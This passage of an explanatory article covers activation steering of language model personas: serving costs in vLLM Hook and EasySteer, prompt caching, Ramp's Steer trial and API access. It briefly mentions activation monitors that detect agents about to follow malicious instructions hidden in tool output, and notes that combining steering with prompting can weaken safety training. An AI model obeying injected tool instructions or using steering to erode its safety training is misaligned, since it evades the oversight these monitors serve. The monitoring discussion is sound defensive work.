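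Persona steering doesn't necessarily need a notice on every message. Many companies keep their system prompts private, and a constant, mild increase in warmth is a similar product decision. The case for disclosure is stronger when steering makes answers less useful, changes between requests, or makes the assistant more flattering or persuasive. A company could return a label for the vector and its strength with each answer, much as Anthropic's API now reports a model switch. Outside researchers could then tell which version of the character they had tested.

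### Serving different characters in one batch

Companies run language models on inference engines, software that lets a GPU process many users' requests in a batch. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source engine, provides no way to read or change a model's activations, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's plug-in, which IBM maintains, adds this access. The developer sets the layers, vector, method and strength in a configuration file, and each request can override them.

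All requests in a batch use the same weights. If one pupil wants a funny homework assistant and another wants a serious one, the engine therefore has to steer each pupil's activations separately before both pass through the next layer together.

Steering adds very little arithmetic. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, while the layer performs roughly 200 million multiplications. Most of the delay probably comes from interrupting an optimised process. Inference engines save time by recording a sequence of GPU operations once and replaying it, and ordinary code for changing activations can't run during the replay. The new version of vLLM Hook builds the steering into the recording, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure.

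Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, do give figures for their own steering software, which also runs on vLLM. They measured how many tokens per second a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote with and without steering. The reductions were:

| Steering | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
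| One vector, all 28 layers | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors, all 28 layers | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to a busy service, where a loss of 4% to 9% seems acceptable. The first column is closer to what someone running a model alone on a home computer would notice. Xu and colleagues call the overhead minimal, which is fair for large batches but less so for a single user.

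In the same long-answer batch test, two older steering tools generated 317 and 653 tokens per second, compared with 7,074 for EasySteer. Most of the delay came from the software around steering, but someone who tried those tools could easily have concluded that steering itself was too slow for a product.

The test used vectors made entirely of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the answers. It therefore measured only the software's overhead. A real persona might add another expense, because a vector that makes an assistant chattier also makes it write more tokens, and the company pays for each one. The relative slowdown from steering may be smaller in a larger model, which does more work in each layer.

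Steering can also interfere with prompt caching. When many conversations start with the same system prompt, an engine can compute the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them. If a developer steers the prompt tokens, those keys and values depend on the steering vector and strength, so two users with different settings can't share them. Steering only the model's answers avoids this problem for the system prompt.

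EasySteer is fast, but the vector it applies can still be inappropriate, as one of its own demonstrations shows. A user asks the model to comfort Alice, whose dog has died. With a happiness vector, the model says it is sorry and then calls losing a beloved pet a special and joyful occasion. Constantly steering towards a pleasant trait made the answer cruel. A developer could limit the steering to certain tokens or situations, but someone still has to work out when cheerfulness is unwelcome.

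### Monitoring the same activations

The access needed for steering also allows monitoring. vLLM Hook can copy activations from selected layers without altering the answer. One of its examples estimates the risk that a model will invent facts, before the model writes its first token. Another checks for signs that an agent is about to follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Both use computation the model has already done, so the company doesn't need a second model to read everything.

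A company could also use the copied activations to watch for persona drift, but it would still have to score some of the answers. Copying activations takes time and memory, and Ko and colleagues advise monitoring only a few layers.

### Ramp's trial with 1,280 answers

Ramp, a financial software company, has built a public experiment called Steer. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how it works. A user enters almost any concept, such as existentialism or the cartoon scientist Rick Sanchez. The system then builds a vector for that concept and opens a chat with the steered model.

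Ramp began with Qwen 2.5 7B, which broke down easily under strong steering. When steered towards pizza, it could switch to Mandarin mid-answer. The team had also chosen low, medium and strong settings using the concept "Ramp" and applied them to every other concept. A strength that gently moved the model towards expense management could make it incoherent when steering towards 17th-century Dutch painting.

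The team then moved to Gemma 3 27B, which stayed in English but needed new layers and strengths. To find them, they tried eight sets of layers at five strengths, testing each of the 40 combinations on four concepts and eight prompts. Each combination produced about 32 answers, for a total of 1,280, which ZenML mistakenly gives as the number of configurations. A judge model scored the answers, and the team counted those that were too broken to use.

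The third column below multiplies the number of layers by the strength, as a rough measure of the total push:

| Layers steered | Strength at each layer | Total push | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, spread across the network | 0.75 | 3.8 | 0% |
| 12 in the middle | 0.75 | 9.0 | 13% |
| 13, middle to late | 0.55 | 7.2 | 57% |
| 12 late | 0.55 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 19, middle to late | 0.55 | 10.5 | 100% |
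| All 38 candidates | 0.35 | 13.3 | 73% |

Ramp chose the five spread-out layers. In Gemma 3, these layers attend to the whole conversation, while most of the others attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Ramp's team thinks this wider attention helps the model work a concept into its reasoning. But the five layers also received the smallest total push, so some of their advantage may come from weaker steering. The evidence against late layers is stronger, because steering them produced far more broken answers than steering the 12 middle layers, even though the total push was smaller.

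With only about 32 answers per setting, the true failure rate could be nearly 10% even if none of the answers were broken. A public chatbot would need a much larger test. ZenML's description of the chosen layers as a practical default rather than a general rule is fair.

Steer now offers three presets based on tests of several kinds of concept. Presets suit a tool in which users can type anything, but a preset may not produce the same intensity for every concept. A company with ten fixed traits could do better by calibrating each one separately, as Jin and colleagues did.

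The project earned no revenue, so Ramp couldn't justify keeping expensive GPUs running all day. But loading the model from scratch each time took 60 to 120 seconds. The team cut the wait to between 5 and 12 seconds by saving a snapshot of the computer's memory with the model already loaded. Once the snapshot is restored, the system only has to load the user's vector.

### Who can steer a model

Anyone with suitable hardware can steer an open-weight model, using software such as vLLM Hook or EasySteer. The owner of a closed model can steer it too, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. Most API customers of closed models cannot, so they are limited to system prompts and, in some cases, paid fine-tuning.

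A provider could offer approved vectors as an API setting without revealing the model's weights. Goodfire's Auto Steer was a broadly similar tool for Llama models, with mixed results. The provider would have to limit the vectors and strengths customers could use and test them together with customers' prompts, because combining steering with prompting can weaken safety training. It would also have to recalibrate every vector whenever it updated the model, and keep old versions available for customers who depend on them.

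None of these cases involves a commercial product that sets its assistant's personality by steering. Golden Gate Claude was a one-day demonstration, Steer is an experiment, and the Fable 5 safeguard had nothing to do with personality. Activation capping could plausibly keep an assistant in character, but Lu and colleagues tested it only in research. Some company may be steering personalities without announcing it. A "warmth" slider in an app wouldn't prove this, because the slider could just as easily insert a different sentence into the system prompt.
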